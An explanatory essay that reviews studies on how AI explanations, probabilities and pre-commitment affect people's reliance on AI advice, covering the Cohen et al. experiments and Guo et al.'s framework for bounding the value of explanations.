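Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Persuasion Paradox*, reported three experiments with university students, two of which compared kinds of support. In one, 100 students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing piece of a pattern. In the other, 80 students answered reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In each, the AI was right about six of the ten items. Different groups saw the AI's answer alone, with an explanation, or with the probability it gave each option. One group in the puzzle experiment had no AI.

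| Task and support | Right AI answers followed | Wrong AI answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, AI-written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

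The first version, from April 2026, claimed that on the puzzles, probabilities led to significantly higher accuracy and better error correction than explanations did. The evidence was weak. The main significance test compared all the conditions at once, including students without AI and an automated policy, so it could not show that probabilities beat explanations. For each task, the paper also gave the same test statistic for accuracy and error correction. These are different measures, so at least one figure is probably a mistake.

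In August 2026 Cohen and colleagues published a revision, retitled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, that dropped the claim. They now report that nothing they added to the AI's answer significantly improved accuracy on the puzzles, and that the differences in error correction were not significant either. With only 20 students in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

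The LSAT result still held after the revision. AI-written explanations helped students both to follow right answers and to correct wrong ones, and the students did better than the AI alone, which answered 60% of the questions correctly. Cohen and colleagues now conclude that the best kind of support depends on the task, but they can't say which feature of the task matters, because the two experiments also used different AI models and explanations. The probabilities differed in quality too, and on the LSAT the model was often almost certain of a wrong answer.

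### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

One plausible reason for the LSAT result is that students could check the explanation against the question. Everything they needed was on the page, and following an argument is easier than constructing one.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let q be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that an output is wrong, L the loss from accepting a wrong output, and k the cost of checking. If checking reliably reveals errors, it is worthwhile when

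q × L > k

Suppose a loan officer thinks 10% of recommendations are wrong, and accepting a wrong one loses her employer the equivalent of 20 minutes' work. The expected benefit of checking a recommendation is therefore 2 minutes' work. If she needs 5 minutes to find the applicant's debts in a long file, checking isn't worthwhile. If an explanation gives the page number and shortens the search to 1 minute, it is.

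But the explanation may also sound so convincing that she lowers her estimate of the error rate to 2%. The expected benefit of a check is then only 0.4 minutes, so she skips it, even though the explanation has made checking easy enough to take just a minute.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) interprets the experiment by Kim and colleagues using a similar distinction, between features that make an answer easier to verify and features that make it look more authoritative. Sources gave participants something to check, and agreement with wrong answers fell. When an explanation accompanied the sources, agreement with wrong answers rose again, from 68.2% to 76.9%.

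By this reasoning, explanations are more useful when a reviewer can compare them with something in front of her. She can check "The credit report on page 3 lists two missed payments" in seconds. But the file isn't enough to check "Your debts took 0.11 off the score", because it contains the debts but not their effect on the model. A heatmap is somewhere in between, since it shows a doctor where to look but leaves her to make the diagnosis.

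### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for overreliance into two main kinds, explaining the system and encouraging people to weigh the evidence themselves. One way to encourage this is to make reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the AI's.

In Cohen and colleagues' remaining experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles in three stages. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own and 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer. After they saw an explanation, either a text or a heatmap, their accuracy was 48.8%, which is not a significant change, but their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

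When the AI disagreed with them, students who were least confident in their first answer adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time, compared with 36% for the most confident. Recording an initial judgement can therefore help a reviewer resist the AI's answer, but this is useful only if her confidence is justified, because a confident reviewer can also reject a correct output.

Participants in both this experiment and the bird experiment made their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer, so neither shows how people would have behaved if they had seen the answer first. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* also describes a 2025 study of three interventions against overreliance. Each reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but they generally failed to make reliance more appropriate. Some participants became more confident after relying on the AI when they shouldn't have,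 or after not relying on it when they should have. If an intervention makes people more sceptical of everything the AI says, they will catch more wrong answers but also reject more correct ones. The explanations in the loan example had the opposite effect.

Another option is to use human judgement only when the AI is unsure. Cohen and colleagues calculated that if software had accepted the AI's answer to a puzzle whenever its top choice was well ahead of the next, and used the student's answer otherwise, accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60% for the AI alone. This is only a benchmark, because nobody worked under the policy and the calculation reused answers from students who had seen the probabilities. The policy would also accept every error the AI was confident about, which makes it risky for an overseer who is looking for those errors.

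### How much an explanation could help at best

Experiments often find no benefit from explanations. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 370 results on AI-assisted decisions, about half of which involved explanations. On average, explanations did not significantly improve the decisions. But a null result is hard to interpret if nobody knows how much improvement was possible. The explanation may have been poor, people may have ignored it, or the task may have been one where no explanation could help.

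Guo and colleagues therefore calculate the possible improvement first. Their method needs four things: the possible facts of the case (the states s), the available decisions (the actions a), a score u(a, s) for each decision given the facts, and data on how often each state occurs with each kind of case file. It compares two ideal decision-makers. One knows only how common each state is and always makes the same best choice:

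R₀ = max over a of E[ u(a, s) ]

The other also reads the case file x and uses it perfectly:

R_X = E[ max over a of E[ u(a, s) | x ] ]

The difference, R_X − R₀, is the most anyone could gain from using the file better. Guo and colleagues call it the theoretic value of explanation, although it doesn't depend on any particular explanation.

Suppose that 70 of the 100 loan applicants would repay and every correct decision scores 1. Someone who ignored the files would do best by approving everyone, for an average score of 0.70. If someone who used the files perfectly would average 0.88, the largest possible gain over approving everyone is 0.18. If perfect use of the files would average only 0.71, no experiment on explanations for this task could find a large benefit over approving everyone.

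The next step is to measure how much of this gain people already achieve without explanations. The reviewers in that condition scored 0.76, so an explanation can add at most 0.12. Guo and colleagues call this remainder, which human judgement does not already capture, the human-complementary value. Finally, an experiment measures how much providing the explanation changes the score, which is the behavioural value. In the loan example this is 0.80 − 0.76 = 0.04, or a third of what was available. This score treats all mistakes as equally bad. If accepting a wrong output were worse than overriding a right one, u would have to reflect that, and the behavioural value could be negative.

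Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed only from the case file and the AI's output is worth nothing to an ideal decision-maker who already has both:

R(file, output, explanation) = R(file, output)

The explanation contains no information that wasn't already in the file or the output, so it can help real people only because they don't extract everything from the file themselves, perhaps because they overlook something or have too little time. Before building anything, designers can ask what reviewers currently miss in the file and how the explanation would help them find it. The proof doesn't cover explanations that bring in outside material, such as a source that isn't in the file, because that material can add information about the case.

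Guo and colleagues apply the method to a case where a doctor must use a chest X-ray and other records to decide whether a patient needs a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, an unnecessary one scores 0, and no biopsy scores 0.5. Using the patient's data perfectly would add about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score without the data, so an explanation could help.

Guo and colleagues then measured how much four kinds of explanation reveal about the disease without the X-ray. Two were the attribution methods LIME and SHAP, and two were similar past cases, one with the same prediction and one with a different prediction. The past cases revealed more than the attributions, but all four fell far short of the full 0.12, so a doctor would still have to get most of the information from the X-ray. They caution that this ranking may not match how useful the explanations are in practice, since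 an explanation that reveals little on its own could still direct a doctor to the right part of the image.

The estimates depend on enough data. Because almost every X-ray is unique, a naive calculation would treat each one as a perfect predictor of its own outcome and imply that flawless decisions were possible. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases and checking the result on data they had set aside. The estimated maximum also accounts only for information in the data. A doctor who has examined the patient, or a loan officer who has met the applicant, may know something the file leaves out and could exceed it.
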